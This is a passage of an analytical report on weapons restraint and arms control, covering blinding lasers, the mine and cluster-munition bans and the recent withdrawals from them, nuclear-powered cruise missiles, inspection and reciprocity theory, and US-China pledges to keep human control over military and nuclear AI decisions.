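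Lesser incidents have caused many disputes. In October 1998 a laser apparently injured two crew members of an American helicopter in Bosnia, and a spokesman could not say where it had come from (U.S. Department of Defense, *DoD News Briefing*, 1998). In 2018 the United States accused Chinese personnel in Djibouti of injuring two American airmen with a laser, which China denied. In 2023 the Philippines said that a Chinese coast guard ship had temporarily blinded some of its sailors. China replied that its crew had been measuring the other ship's distance and speed. In 2025 Germany made a similar complaint about a Chinese warship, and Britain made one about a Russian ship.

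None of these incidents is a clear violation. They happened outside open war, and nobody showed that the lasers were designed to blind permanently. A state can harass pilots and sailors in this way without using a banned weapon.

High-energy lasers have entered service against drones and rockets. Laser Wars describes Israel as the first country to formally deploy a fully proven one for air defence, in late December 2025, and notes that the US Army had kept laser weapons overseas for years. These weapons burn through their targets and are not designed to blind, so the protocol allows them. They could still blind a pilot or bystander, and their users have to take precautions against that.

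### Banning a purpose

A technical limit would have worked badly, because one low enough to exclude weapons would also have excluded equipment that armies used every day. Human Rights Watch calculated that a range-finder emitting 10 millijoules in 14 billionths of a second reaches a peak power of roughly a megawatt, and designators are even more powerful. Technical definitions are also easy to evade. The Hague declaration of 1899 banned gas only when it came from projectiles, so in 1915 Germany released chlorine from canisters. Protocol IV does not mention power or wavelength, so better lasers have not made it obsolete. This is part of its appeal as a model in the UN talks on autonomous weapons.

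The drawback is that an inspector cannot establish a weapon's purpose by examining it. The Army and Perry's office disagreed about whether the LCMS was designed to blind, even though both had access to the same documents. A foreign government would know much less. The protocol provides for no inspections, and delegates ran out of time to consider even an Austrian proposal that parties consult one another about problems.

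The Biological Weapons Convention also depends on purpose, and the Soviet Union exploited that for twenty years. Cheating on the laser ban has been less tempting because blinding lasers offer much less. Widespread use in a war would also be hard to hide, since it would leave hundreds of soldiers with similar retinal burns. A few isolated injuries or an unused stockpile would be much harder to interpret.

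## Weapons given up and then taken back: landmines, cluster munitions and the nuclear-powered cruise missile

Between December 2025 and February 2026, five European states left the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines because they feared a Russian attack. Many armies had relied on mines for decades before they gave them up, which makes the mine ban a harder test of restraint than the ban on blinding lasers. Lithuania, one of the five, had already left a similar treaty on cluster munitions. The United States worked on a cruise missile powered by a nuclear reactor and dropped it in 1964, though no treaty required it to. Russia has been testing such a missile.

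### The bans of 1997 and 2008

An anti-personnel mine explodes when someone steps on it or disturbs it, sometimes decades after the war has ended. The conference that banned blinding lasers worked by consensus, so states that wanted to keep mines could block a ban there. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa within 14 months to sign a complete ban. According to *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), in the newsletter Global Rift, the plan relied on campaign groups and on small and middle powers that already agreed with one another. In December 1997, 122 countries signed the treaty, which came into force in March 1999.

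States that wanted to keep mines could no longer block the treaty, but they could refuse to join it. At the final talks in Oslo, the United States asked for an exemption for Korea, more time to comply and an easier way to withdraw in wartime. The other governments refused, and the United States stayed out, as did Russia, China, India, Pakistan and both Koreas.

Parties to the Mine Ban Treaty promise "never under any circumstances" to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. They have four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear their land of them. The treaty still allows anti-vehicle mines and devices that a soldier sets off by hand, so armies kept partial substitutes.

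Cluster munitions open in the air and scatter small bomblets over a wide area. Many bomblets fail to explode and then endanger civilians much as mines do. Lamberth and Scharre think the success of the mine campaign probably made the 2008 ban on cluster munitions possible. The United States, Russia, China, Israel and Ukraine never joined the ban, nor did Finland, Estonia, Latvia, Poland or Romania.

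The figures below come mainly from the annual reports of the campaigns behind the two treaties, as reported in ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026), Landmine Monitor (2025), Human Rights Watch (2026) and Handicap International's *Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026).

| | Anti-personnel mines | Cluster munitions |
|---|---|---|
| Parties in late 2026 | 162 | 112 |
| Stocks that parties have destroyed | More than 55 million mines | 1.49 million munitions, containing 179 million bomblets |
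| Recent use by parties | Ukraine; Thailand also accuses Cambodia, which denies it | None confirmed since 2008 |
| Recent use by other states | Russia, Myanmar, Iran, North Korea | Russia, Ukraine, Myanmar, Iran, Thailand |
| People killed or injured in 2025 | 6,929, including by other unexploded weapons | 1,063 |

The destroyed stockpiles are the best evidence that the treaties changed what states did. Finland had put off joining the mine ban for years because it wanted mines to defend its long border with Russia, but it joined in 2012 and destroyed about a million mines. Poland joined the same year and destroyed a similar number. This was deep cooperation by the standard of Downs and colleagues, because both governments gave up a weapon they had, and Finland plainly valued it. Trade in mines has virtually ended, according to Human Rights Watch (2024).

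Casualties are a poorer measure of the treaties' effect. Recorded mine casualties fell from about 9,000 in 1999 to fewer than 4,000 in 2013 and have since risen again. About half of those in 2025 were in Myanmar and Syria, which never joined the mine treaty. Improvised mines, mostly the work of armed groups, caused more casualties in 2024 than factory-made ones. The mine-clearance charity MAG (2026) reports that cluster munition casualties rose by nearly 240 percent in 2025, to 1,063, but 927 of these were in Ukraine, and neither Ukraine nor Russia belongs to the cluster munition treaty.

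The mine ban has influenced some states outside it more than others. The United States stopped exporting anti-personnel mines in 1992 and hardly used them after the 1991 Gulf War. But Myanmar's army has laid them every year since monitoring began in 1999, and Russia used them in Chechnya.

### Five states leave the mine ban

In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended withdrawal, saying that the military threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly. Two weeks later Finland's government announced that it also intended to withdraw. The parliaments of all five countries approved withdrawal by large majorities.

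| State | Parliamentary vote in 2025 | Formal notice | Withdrawal took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latvia | 16 April, 66 to 14 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Lithuania | 8 May, 107 to 0 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Estonia | 4 June, 81 to 1 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 19 June, 157 to 18 | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 25 June, 413 to 15 (lower house) | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

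More states have left the Mine Ban Treaty than any other humanitarian disarmament treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*. Lithuania's parliament had voted 103 to 1 in July 2024 to leave the cluster munitions convention as well. That withdrawal took effect on 6 March 2025 and was the first by any state from a humanitarian disarmament convention, according to Cluster Munition Monitor (2025).

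The timing suggests how much pressure the mine ban could withstand. Russia seized Crimea in 2014, but Finland went on destroying its mines until 2015 and Poland until 2016. Neither left the treaty in 2022, when Russia invaded the rest of Ukraine. By 2025 they had watched three years of that war. Russian minefields had helped to stop Ukraine's counteroffensive in 2023, and Russia was attacking with small groups of infantry, which anti-vehicle mines do little to stop. The governments also had new reason to doubt that the United States would defend them. The threat and the apparent value of mines had both increased, and it is hard to say which mattered more in their decision to leave.

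### How a state leaves

Both treaties allow any party to withdraw. A withdrawing state must notify the other parties, the UN Secretary-General and the Security Council, and explain its reasons in full. Withdrawal takes effect six months later, but if the state is in an armed conflict at that point, it remains bound until the conflict ends.

Governments are more willing to join a treaty they can leave. But a ban on a weapon of war would achieve little if a party could drop it as soon as fighting began, so the negotiators added the wartime condition. The United States had objected to this kind of restriction in Oslo.

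Under this condition, a government that expects an attack has to leave at least six months before the war starts, or it may be unable to leave lawfully at all. The rule keeps states in the treaty during a war, but it also gives a state that fears one a reason to leave early. The Baltic states, Finland and Poland left while they were at peace, which Ukraine could not do because it was already at war.

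### Ukraine's suspension and the American transfers

Ukraine joined the mine ban treaty in 2006 with millions of Soviet-made mines in its stores. It missed its 2010 deadline for destroying them, so it still had a large stock when Russia invaded in 2022. On 29 June 2025 President Volodymyr Zelensky signed a decree on leaving the treaty. Since the war would have prevented a withdrawal from taking effect, Ukraine instead notified the United Nations in July that it was suspending the treaty's operation, relying on the general rule of treaty law about fundamental changes of circumstances. Global Rift reports that Ukraine's foreign ministry argued that Russia's mass use of mines had created "an asymmetric advantage for the aggressor".

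Landmine Monitor calls the suspension unlawful, and the treaty's text supports that view. Parties accept the ban under all circumstances, the treaty allows no reservations, and the drafters clearly had war in mind when they wrote the withdrawal clause. If a country could suspend the treaty because it had been invaded, the clause's wartime condition would mean very little. Ukraine's military argument is much stronger than its legal one, because Russia was never bound by the treaty and uses mines on a huge scale.

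The United States supplied Ukraine with both cluster munitions and anti-personnel mines. President Biden approved cluster munitions in July 2023 because Ukraine was running out of ordinary artillery shells, in effect the substitute for them, and American stocks were low too. Washington had announced at least seven transfers of cluster munitions by October 2024, according to JURIST's *Human Rights Watch calls on nations to strengthen cluster munitions ban*. In November and December 2024 it also announced two transfers of anti-personnel mines, which apparently ended the 1992 export moratorium. American officials said that Russian infantry was now advancing on foot ahead of its vehicles, and that these mines would become inert when their batteries ran down.

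None of this broke a treaty the United States had joined, but US policy has since moved further from the bans. In December 2025 the United States voted for the first time against the General Assembly's annual resolution supporting the cluster munitions convention. Russia cast the only other vote against. In August 2026 the State Department told Congress of a plan to send Ukraine nearly 50,000 American-made cluster munitions from Türkiye, partly through a Bulgarian company. Handicap International points out that Bulgaria is a party to the convention, which forbids members from assisting in transfers.

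### The argument over the withdrawals

Defenders of the withdrawals say a treaty that binds Finland but not Russia only helps Russia. Mines are cheap, slow an attacker, and let a small army hold a long border while it waits for help. The five states also remain parties to an older agreement that requires armies to record minefields and protect civilians from them. Finland's government said it did not plan to lay mines in peacetime.

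Critics reply that the people most likely to suffer are the defenders' own civilians. Mark Hiznay, an editor of Landmine Monitor, warned that clearing the land and helping new victims could take decades and "enormous resources" (Landmine Monitor, 2025). *Lithuania’s departure from the Convention on Cluster Munition creates dangers*, a commentary reposted by Counter-IED Report, argues that leaving the convention could put Lithuanians at greater risk, although the decision was meant to reassure them.

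The two sides also disagree about whether mines work. In 1996 the Red Cross published *Anti-personnel Landmines: Friend or Foe?*, in which Patrick Blagden, a retired British brigadier, examined 26 conflicts and found little evidence that anti-personnel mines had decided battles. Campaigners used this to argue that armies would lose little by giving them up. The fighting in Ukraine weakens that argument but does not refute it, because most Russian minefields combine anti-personnel mines with anti-vehicle mines, which are legal. Armies add anti-personnel mines partly to stop soldiers from clearing the anti-vehicle mines by hand. A state could instead cover its anti-vehicle mines with drones and artillery, if it had enough of both.

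The five states have so far faced few diplomatic consequences for withdrawing. UN officials and many delegations criticised the withdrawals, but ICBL-CMC's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) describes the public reaction of other parties as "relatively muted". Many of those parties are military allies of the five and share their fear of Russia. In November 2026 Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026) reported that Poland and Finland planned to manufacture millions of anti-personnel mines.

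### Project Pluto, 1957 to 1964

The nuclear-powered cruise missile is a much simpler case, because the United States gave it up alone. In 1957 the Air Force and the Atomic Energy Commission asked the Livermore laboratory in California to develop an engine for one, under the name Project Pluto. The missile would take in air, heat it in a reactor and force it out the back, so it would not run out of fuel as an ordinary missile does. Planners imagined it flying low at about three times the speed of sound and dropping hydrogen bombs on a series of targets.

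The engine worked in ground tests. A first version ran for a few seconds in the Nevada desert in May 1961, and a more powerful one ran for about five minutes on 20 May 1964. Six weeks later the Pentagon cancelled the project, which had cost about $260 million. Technical failure therefore cannot explain the decision.

The United States cancelled Pluto, its nuclear-powered cruise missile project, mostly because of ballistic missiles. When the project began, the United States had none that could reach the Soviet Union from American soil. By 1964 it had hundreds, along with missile submarines. Ballistic missiles could reach their targets in about half an hour, and the Soviet Union had no effective defence against them. The cruise missile would have been slower, and building and testing it would have cost far more than the engine work had.

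The missile was also dangerous to its owner. Its reactor had almost no shielding and would have left some radioactive material along a route that might have crossed allied countries. Nobody found a good place to test it in flight. One proposal was to fly it over the Pacific and then sink it in deep water, but engineers could not rule out losing control of it. Some officials also thought the weapon was provocative, since the Soviet Union might respond by building one that the United States could not stop.

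In the Verfassungsblog essay, Maas lists nuclear-powered cruise missiles among the weapons that the United States did not pursue because of risk and treaty commitments. The risk was real, but no treaty prohibited the missiles. The 1963 test ban prohibited nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, but not reactors. The danger and expense might have been tolerable if the weapon had been irreplaceable, but with ballistic missiles available, there was little reason to accept either.

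### Russia's Burevestnik

In the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the Soviet Union and the United States agreed to limit their defences against ballistic missiles. Lamberth and Scharre count it among the agreements that worked for a time and then collapsed. The United States withdrew in 2002, after giving the required six months' notice, so that it could build defences against countries such as North Korea.

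On 1 March 2018 President Putin announced several new weapons, which he presented as a response to that withdrawal. One was a nuclear-powered cruise missile, later named Burevestnik. Its range was almost unlimited, so it could approach from a direction that American radars and interceptors do not cover. Development went badly, and in August 2019 an explosion at a test site on the White Sea killed at least five Russian nuclear specialists. American officials believed the specialists had been recovering a Burevestnik from the sea.

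In October 2025 General Valery Gerasimov, the head of Russia's armed forces, told Putin that the missile had flown 14,000 kilometres in about 15 hours on the 21st. He stressed that it could get past missile and air defences, and Putin ordered preparations to put it into service. If the figures are right, its average speed was about 930 kilometres an hour, roughly that of an airliner. A fighter aircraft could shoot it down if anyone detected it.

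Missile defence only partly explains the project. The United States has a few dozen interceptors designed to stop long-range missiles, and Russia has well over a thousand warheads that could reach it. Existing Russian missiles could therefore overwhelm the defence without Burevestnik. Russian planners may worry about what the United States could build later, especially since President Trump announced a much larger shield, the Golden Dome, in 2025. The missile also gives Putin something to show off and perhaps to bargain with. The weapon was still not clearly useful, but ballistic missiles no longer looked like a guaranteed substitute for it, and Russia's government was willing to accept risks that the Pentagon had not wanted to run.

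### Restraint with and without a treaty

Finland and Poland took back a weapon they had given up, but no government reversed itself on the nuclear-powered cruise missile. The United States cancelled its project, Pluto, in 1964, and Russia later took up the idea. The American decision could not bind other countries and did not even create an expectation that they would follow. The cancellation lasted in the United States through the arms build-up of the 1980s because the reasons for it still held there.

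A treaty and a strong norm did not keep the most threatened members in the mine ban, but they made leaving slower and more public. Each of the five states that left had to win a vote, give its reasons and wait six months, which gave its neighbours and critics time to respond. Russia had no such obligations with Burevestnik, and had already begun testing the missile when Putin described it publicly.

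Leaving the treaty also did not replace the mines that members had given up. Finland and Poland could withdraw in half a year, but they no longer had their old stocks and had to plan new production. Ukraine could use mines sooner, partly because it had failed to destroy all of its own. The members that complied most fully were therefore the least prepared when they changed their minds, which is a problem for the treaty.

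Most parties have stayed, and Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga joined the mine ban while the five were leaving. But the total of 162 overstates how well the ban has survived, because most of those states face no invasion and give up little by remaining. Norway is a better test because it belongs to NATO and borders Russia, and it has stayed in both treaties. Its foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, said he regretted Finland's decision to leave and warned that weakening the commitment would make it easier for warring parties elsewhere to use mines again. But Norway's border with Russia is only about 200 kilometres long and lies in the Arctic, while Finland's is more than 1,300. Belarus also remains in the mine ban, but as Russia's closest ally it has much less reason to fear a Russian attack.

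## What the weapons cases have in common and where they differ

Finland and Poland destroyed their anti-personnel mines and later decided they needed them. Most of the other governments in these cases gave up weapons their armed forces thought they could do without. In the table, military utility means how useful officials thought the weapon was when they made the decision, and retaliation means retaliation in kind.

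| Case | Stage reached | Utility as judged then | Substitutes | Cost | Norm | Fear of retaliation | Treaty and its timing | Verification | Did restraint last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainmaking, US, 1972 | Used, then stopped | Low | Radar bombing, infrared sensors | Low | Weak | No | 1977, five years later | None | Yes |
| Poison gas, Britain and Germany, 1939–45 | Stocked, not used on each other | Middling, disputed | Explosives, incendiaries | No obstacle | Moderate | Strong | 1925, before the war | None | Throughout the war |
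| Herbicides, US, 1975 | Used, then mostly renounced | Mixed | Little discussed | No obstacle | Growing | No | Part of a bargain over ratifying the 1925 treaty | None | Yes |
| Chemical stockpiles, from 1993 | Stocked, then destroyed | Middling | Nuclear weapons, for some | No obstacle | Strong | Little | 1993, before most of the destruction | Inspections | Mostly; Syria cheated |
| Biological weapons, US, 1969 | Stocked, then destroyed | Low | Nuclear weapons, gas | Low | Moderate | Little | 1972, over two years later | None | Yes |
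| Biological weapons, Soviet Union, 1970s | Expanded despite the ban | Disputed | Nuclear weapons | High but accepted | Weak | No | 1972, soon after the decision to expand | None | There was none |
| Radiological weapons, US, Soviet Union and Britain, 1950s | Studied; two states ran tests | Low | Gas, nuclear weapons | High | Weak | No | None; later talks failed | None | Yes |
| Blinding lasers, US, 1995 | First batch on order | Low to middling | Dazzlers | Modest | Strong | Some | 1995, six weeks later | None | Yes |
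| Anti-personnel mines, Finland and Poland, 2012 | Stocked, then destroyed | High for Finland | Anti-vehicle mines, in part | Low | Strong | No | 1997, before they joined | Reports, no inspections | Until 2026 |
| Nuclear-powered cruise missile, US, 1964 | Engine tested | Low | Ballistic missiles | High | Weak | Some | None | None | Yes, but Russia took up the idea |

### Patterns and exceptions

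The most common reason for giving up a weapon was that it added little to what the armed forces already had. Officials had decided this about rainmaking, American biological weapons and radiological weapons before any treaty existed. According to Scharre and Lamberth, the legal scholars Watts and Crootof also agree that a weapon's effectiveness is arguably the most important influence on whether arms control succeeds.

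The Soviet biological programme fits this pattern worst, because the Soviet Union had the same substitute as the United States, a large nuclear arsenal, but continued its programme. Judgements of a weapon's usefulness depend on who makes them, and in Moscow the weapons' promoters faced no review like the one Kissinger led in Washington.

Treaties less often caused countries to give up a weapon than made an existing decision permanent and extended it to other countries. In *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, Trager (2022) argues that the bans on chemical and biological weapons were relatively easy to agree because some powerful countries valued these weapons less than others they had, so checking compliance mattered less. Of the two bans, only the chemical one got inspectors, which Trager attributes to gas being more effective on the battlefield. The Chemical Weapons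 Convention fits worst with the idea that treaties merely follow decisions. India, for example, gave up its stockpile only after joining.

Publicity often determined when a government acted. The rainmaking flights ended just after Hersh's report, and the Pentagon cancelled its rifle-mounted laser during a public campaign. The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk fits this pattern worst, since the Soviet programme continued for more than a decade afterwards. Exposure seems to work only where a legislature or the press can put pressure on the government. Exposure is not always necessary, since Britain gave up radiological weapons in secret.

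Norms mattered most when the armed forces saw some use for a weapon but could fight without it, as with gas and blinding lasers. They mattered little for radiological weapons, which the generals did not want. Toxins fit this pattern worst, because Nixon renounced every kind for fear of looking hypocritical, even though the American armed forces had barely studied them. The reasoning also risks being circular, since one could call a weapon moderately useful just because a norm seems to have made the difference. For gas, at least, there is separate evidence, since Churchill and Marshall both argued in writing or in meetings that it would be useful.

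### Submarines, bombers and nuclear weapons

If low utility explains restraint, restraint should fail for weapons that states value highly. Submarines and bombers are the best-known examples from the two world wars.

The law of the sea required a submarine to surface, give warning and take the crew aboard before sinking a merchant ship. Lamberth and Scharre recount that Germany tried to follow these rules early in the First World War, but a surfaced submarine was vulnerable even to a lightly armed merchant ship. Obeying the law meant giving up a submarine's main advantage. The threat of retaliation in kind was also weak, because Britain depended on merchant shipping far more than Germany did.

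The Hague Convention of 1907 protected "undefended" cities from bombing. The delegates did not foresee how poorly cities could defend themselves against aircraft. In 1932 Stanley Baldwin told Parliament that "the bomber will always get through". A city with a few anti-aircraft guns was arguably defended and therefore a lawful target, even though the guns could not protect it.

The rules on submarines and bombers allowed the weapons but restricted their use. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that complete bans on submarines and military aircraft might have worked better. Such bans would certainly have been clearer, but the great powers of the time were very unlikely to have accepted them. Submarines and bombers differed from gas both in how much armed forces valued them and in how complicated the rules were, so we cannot tell from the comparison which difference mattered more.

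Nuclear weapons were even more valuable. In 1946 American officials proposed a United Nations authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run the plants that made bomb material. The proposal became the basis of the Baruch Plan, which failed partly because, as Trager notes, the Soviet Union would not accept strict monitoring and sanctions.

Most states have nevertheless gone without nuclear weapons. According to AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, a collection of excerpts, nine states had them in 2023, and only three of those had acquired them since the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970. South Africa gave up bombs it had built, and three former Soviet republics gave up bombs they had inherited. Many other states rely on an alliance with a nuclear power as a substitute for their own weapons. Nuclear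 restraint has therefore largely succeeded, except among the states that value these weapons most.

### Why arms control is rare

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that insp 

ections deter states from arms control because inspectors also see things unrelated to the banned weapon, and what they learn may help their own side in a war. The usual explanation is that states fear their rivals will cheat. The paper considers this incomplete because a state could prove that it was complying by letting its rival's inspectors go wherever they liked, and inspectors cost far less than an arms race.

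Suppose country B promises not to build a certain missile and country A wants to check. B would gain 10 points by cheating undetected and lose 30 if A caught it, so B can't expect to gain by cheating once the chance of detection reaches 25 percent. The agreement is worth 20 points to A, so A will keep it unless it could gain more than that by using what its inspectors have learned to attack B or to build better weapons against it.

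| How A checks | Chance of catching B | What A could gain from B's other secrets | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites only | 10 percent | 0 | B cheats |
| Inspectors at the factory gate | 40 percent | 10 | Both keep the agreement |
| Inspectors anywhere | 90 percent | 35 | A would exploit what it learns, so B refuses |

In this example, inspecting the factory gate satisfies both sides. But if the factory stood inside an important military base, inspectors at the gate might learn secrets worth 25 points to A. Then no form of inspection in the table would work, even if both countries sincerely wanted the agreement. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections did not expose such secrets, the two sides could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat, because they could add inspections until cheating was no longer worthwhile.

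The same arithmetic explains why most of the bans in the comparative table needed no inspectors. If the missile were nearly useless and cheating gained B only 2 points, a detection chance of about 6 percent would be enough, and satellites alone could provide it. Rainmaking and blinding lasers also offered little military advantage. The United States thought the same of biological weapons, but the Soviet Union expected more from them, so the lack of inspections mattered.

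Coe and Vaynman's most striking evidence comes from Iraq, which had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Saddam Hussein's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, so inspectors needed to see them, but he also lived in them. The office in charge of hiding the weapons programmes also protected him. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discussed whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq had weapons to hide.

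The great powers' arms treaties between the world wars also fit the theory. They limited battleships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to count, but not aircraft, because civilian factories could switch to making bombers. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed how few military supplies it had.

In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate their land-based intermediate-range missiles. The Americans had first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised they could not accept such inspections themselves. Negotiators found a narrower method, which included a sensor at a missile factory that could identify a banned missile without revealing the details of permitted ones. This supports the theory, but Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power in the meantime and wanted better relations with the West, so the new inspection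 method may not fully explain the agreement.

Coe and Vaynman suggest that neutral inspectors, better satellites and more open societies would all ease the problem. In a later book, Vaynman also looks for causes inside states. According to *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), a notice of a talk on the book from CSIS, a Washington research institute, Vaynman argues that rivals sometimes make lightly monitored agreements to hedge against uncertainty, especially when that uncertainty comes from domestic instability.

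### Reciprocity in 48 wars

In *The Laws of War as an International Institution*, a draft of a later book, Morrow (2009) tested reciprocity on a much larger set of cases, 48 wars between states. He divided each war into pairs of enemies and rated how each side treated the other on nine subjects, including prisoners, civilians, bombing, and chemical and biological weapons. Of 947 ratings, 41 percent were full compliance, 32 percent high, 21 percent low and 6 percent noncompliance.

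Enemies tended to behave alike. Their ratings matched exactly in just over half of the comparisons and were no more than one level apart in over 90 percent. This does not prove retaliation, because each side might have complied or cheated for its own reasons, and the ratings cover whole wars, so they do not show who moved first. Morrow tries to allow for this in a fuller statistical analysis and still finds reciprocity. The effect was 28 to 162 percent stronger when both sides had ratified the relevant treaty.

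Even so, Morrow concludes that reciprocity is "not a tit-for-tat process", because responses usually did not match the violations that provoked them. This is more cautious than Lamberth and Scharre's summary, in which retaliation almost always followed. An earlier article from the same research, *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007), adds that democracies complied more if they had ratified the treaty, but ratification made no difference for non-democracies.

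The subject of the rule mattered at least as much as reciprocity. Compliance was best with rules on chemical and biological weapons and worst with rules on the treatment of civilians. Morrow argues that this is because soldiers cannot use gas unless their commanders supply it, while any armed soldier can kill a civilian. Governments can therefore more easily keep a promise not to use gas, and their enemies are less likely to mistake one soldier's crime for official policy.

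But the good record on gas comes partly from Morrow's method. The study assumed that every state could have acquired chemical or biological weapons, and it recorded full compliance wherever specialist histories mentioned no use. A poor country that had no gas and never considered buying any would therefore count as complying.

Lamberth and Scharre also quote Morrow's conclusion that "unilateral restraint is rare", which he drew from how states behaved during wars, often when breaking a rule would have helped them. The United States did hold back alone in Nixon's decision on biological weapons and the cancellation of the nuclear-powered cruise missile, but officials thought the country did not need those weapons, so it gave up little.

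Morrow's theory also predicts that a first violation late in a war is more likely to come from the winning side, because one more victory may end the war and the loser can no longer retaliate much. The gas debates of the Second World War offer only mixed support. Churchill in 1944 and Marshall in 1945 considered using gas when their side was winning, but Goebbels and Bormann also wanted to use nerve agents when Germany was losing.

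### Limits of the comparison

The table has only ten rows, and the decisions in it are not independent. Most concern the United States, and some involved the same people. Kissinger handled both biological weapons and rainmaking, and the Ford administration settled its policies on rainmaking and herbicides within the last three months of 1974. If that small group of officials thought about weapons in an unusual way, their thinking would look like a general pattern.

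The surviving documents may also make military utility look more important than it was. The American government asked its staffs to assess what weapons were worth, so their papers contain many such assessments and much less about disgust or shame. The Soviet papers on the decision to expand the biological programme are still secret. The United States had nuclear weapons and a powerful air force, so it could find a substitute for almost any unusual weapon. A poorer country might have valued the same weapons more, as Meselson feared with biological ones.

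Several causes were usually present at once, and they can be hard to separate. *Gaming the Laws of War*, Chilton's review of Morrow's book, gives an example from the Second World War, when about 4 percent of Western prisoners died in German camps, compared with 57 percent of Soviet prisoners. Germany and the Western powers had ratified the relevant treaties and the Soviet Union had not, which fits Morrow's theory. But Nazi racial policy would have produced the same difference without any treaty. Chilton also points out that Morrow studied only wars between states, while most recent wars have been within them.

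It is just as hard to know what would have happened without a treaty. Trager admits that nobody can be very certain which biological weapons states would have built or used, but suspects they would have used them more, because some leaders have been willing to shock and intimidate rival countries and their own people.

The choice of cases is the most serious problem. Most are in the table because a state gave up a weapon. To learn how often low utility leads to restraint, we would also need cases of poor weapons that states kept, and the Soviet biological programme is the only likely example here. The failures were selected too, because submarines and bombers are famous for what they did in the world wars. Across all of Morrow's wars, measured compliance with the rules on bombing and conduct at sea was better than with those on prisoners or civilians, partly because a small war with few aircraft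 or ships could count as much as a major campaign.

No major power in these cases gave up a weapon that its armed forces considered essential and could not replace. One counterexample would disprove this as a general rule, but a list of weapons that states gave up is unlikely to include one, because armed forces try hardest to keep the weapons they think they need.

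## What states and developers have so far held back in AI

No government has yet agreed to give up an AI capability that its armed forces clearly want. The United States and China have promised to keep people in charge of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and an American official says they have since agreed on something similar for other major military actions. UN talks on autonomous weapons are continuing but have not produced any limits. Companies have made more concrete decisions, withholding powerful models from most customers after building them.

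The stages at which a state can give up a weapon also apply to AI, with one complication. Not training a model is equivalent to not developing a weapon, and not releasing a model, or not issuing it to armed forces, is equivalent to not fielding one. But a company can withhold a model from the public and still use it internally every day.

### Human control over nuclear weapons

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" on 16 November 2024, at their last meeting before Biden left office. China had not taken this position before, according to NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024). The United States already held it, and when Biden issued a memorandum on AI and national security that October, his administration had repeated that a human should stay "in the loop" in both informing and carrying out such decisions,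 as Liang (2024) reports in *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security*.

The American and Chinese governments agreed not to give AI control over nuclear weapons, which neither had been planning to do. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the agreement did not come from any concern that either country was about to do so. He called human control a "straightforward proposition" and a good place to start, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024). Leaders have their own reasons not to let a machine start a nuclear war, so they gave up little by making the promise. But an automatic system might look useful to a government that came to fear a surprise attack would kill its leaders before they could respond.

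The promise is also limited to the decision to use nuclear weapons. Either side may still use AI in the systems that inform that decision, for example to interpret radar warnings or recommend targets. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, warns that bringing AI into military decision-making creates new risks even if neither country fully delegates control of its nuclear weapons. Still, Shanahan (2025), an American general writing in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, sees a growing international consensus that AI must never replace human judgement in a nuclear launch.

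### The Washington and Shenzhen summits of 2026

Official talks on AI resumed when Xi visited Washington in September 2026. Asia Times (2026) reported beforehand that Chinese commentators thought the Trump administration had asked for the talks because it feared China was getting ahead. A week before the visit, a group of American and Chinese security experts urged both governments to prepare for an AI system that interfered with a nuclear command network or launched a military cyber operation. Leaders might then have only minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026).

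The US-China summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026), but the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. The two versions of the announcement, both quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that the White House calls the subject "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. China's account of the meeting adds that "AI must be kept under human control".

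Lonergan classifies these steps as confidence-building measures, voluntary arrangements that help rivals communicate and avoid accidental escalation. They aren't arms control, because they include no enforcement or verification and would not slow either country's work on AI. An incident channel could still prevent a war that neither side wanted, but neither government has to give up any capability in order to use one.

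Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He added that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne.

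On paper, the understanding goes well beyond the 2024 statement because it covers conventional war. But Bessent first said it applied to "any military decisions" and then to "major" operations, which could leave out a drone that picks its own target. The word "involved" is just as loose, since a commander who approves a plan in the morning is involved in it even if machines choose every target that afternoon. On the loosest reading, neither army would have to change anything it does. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding will work.

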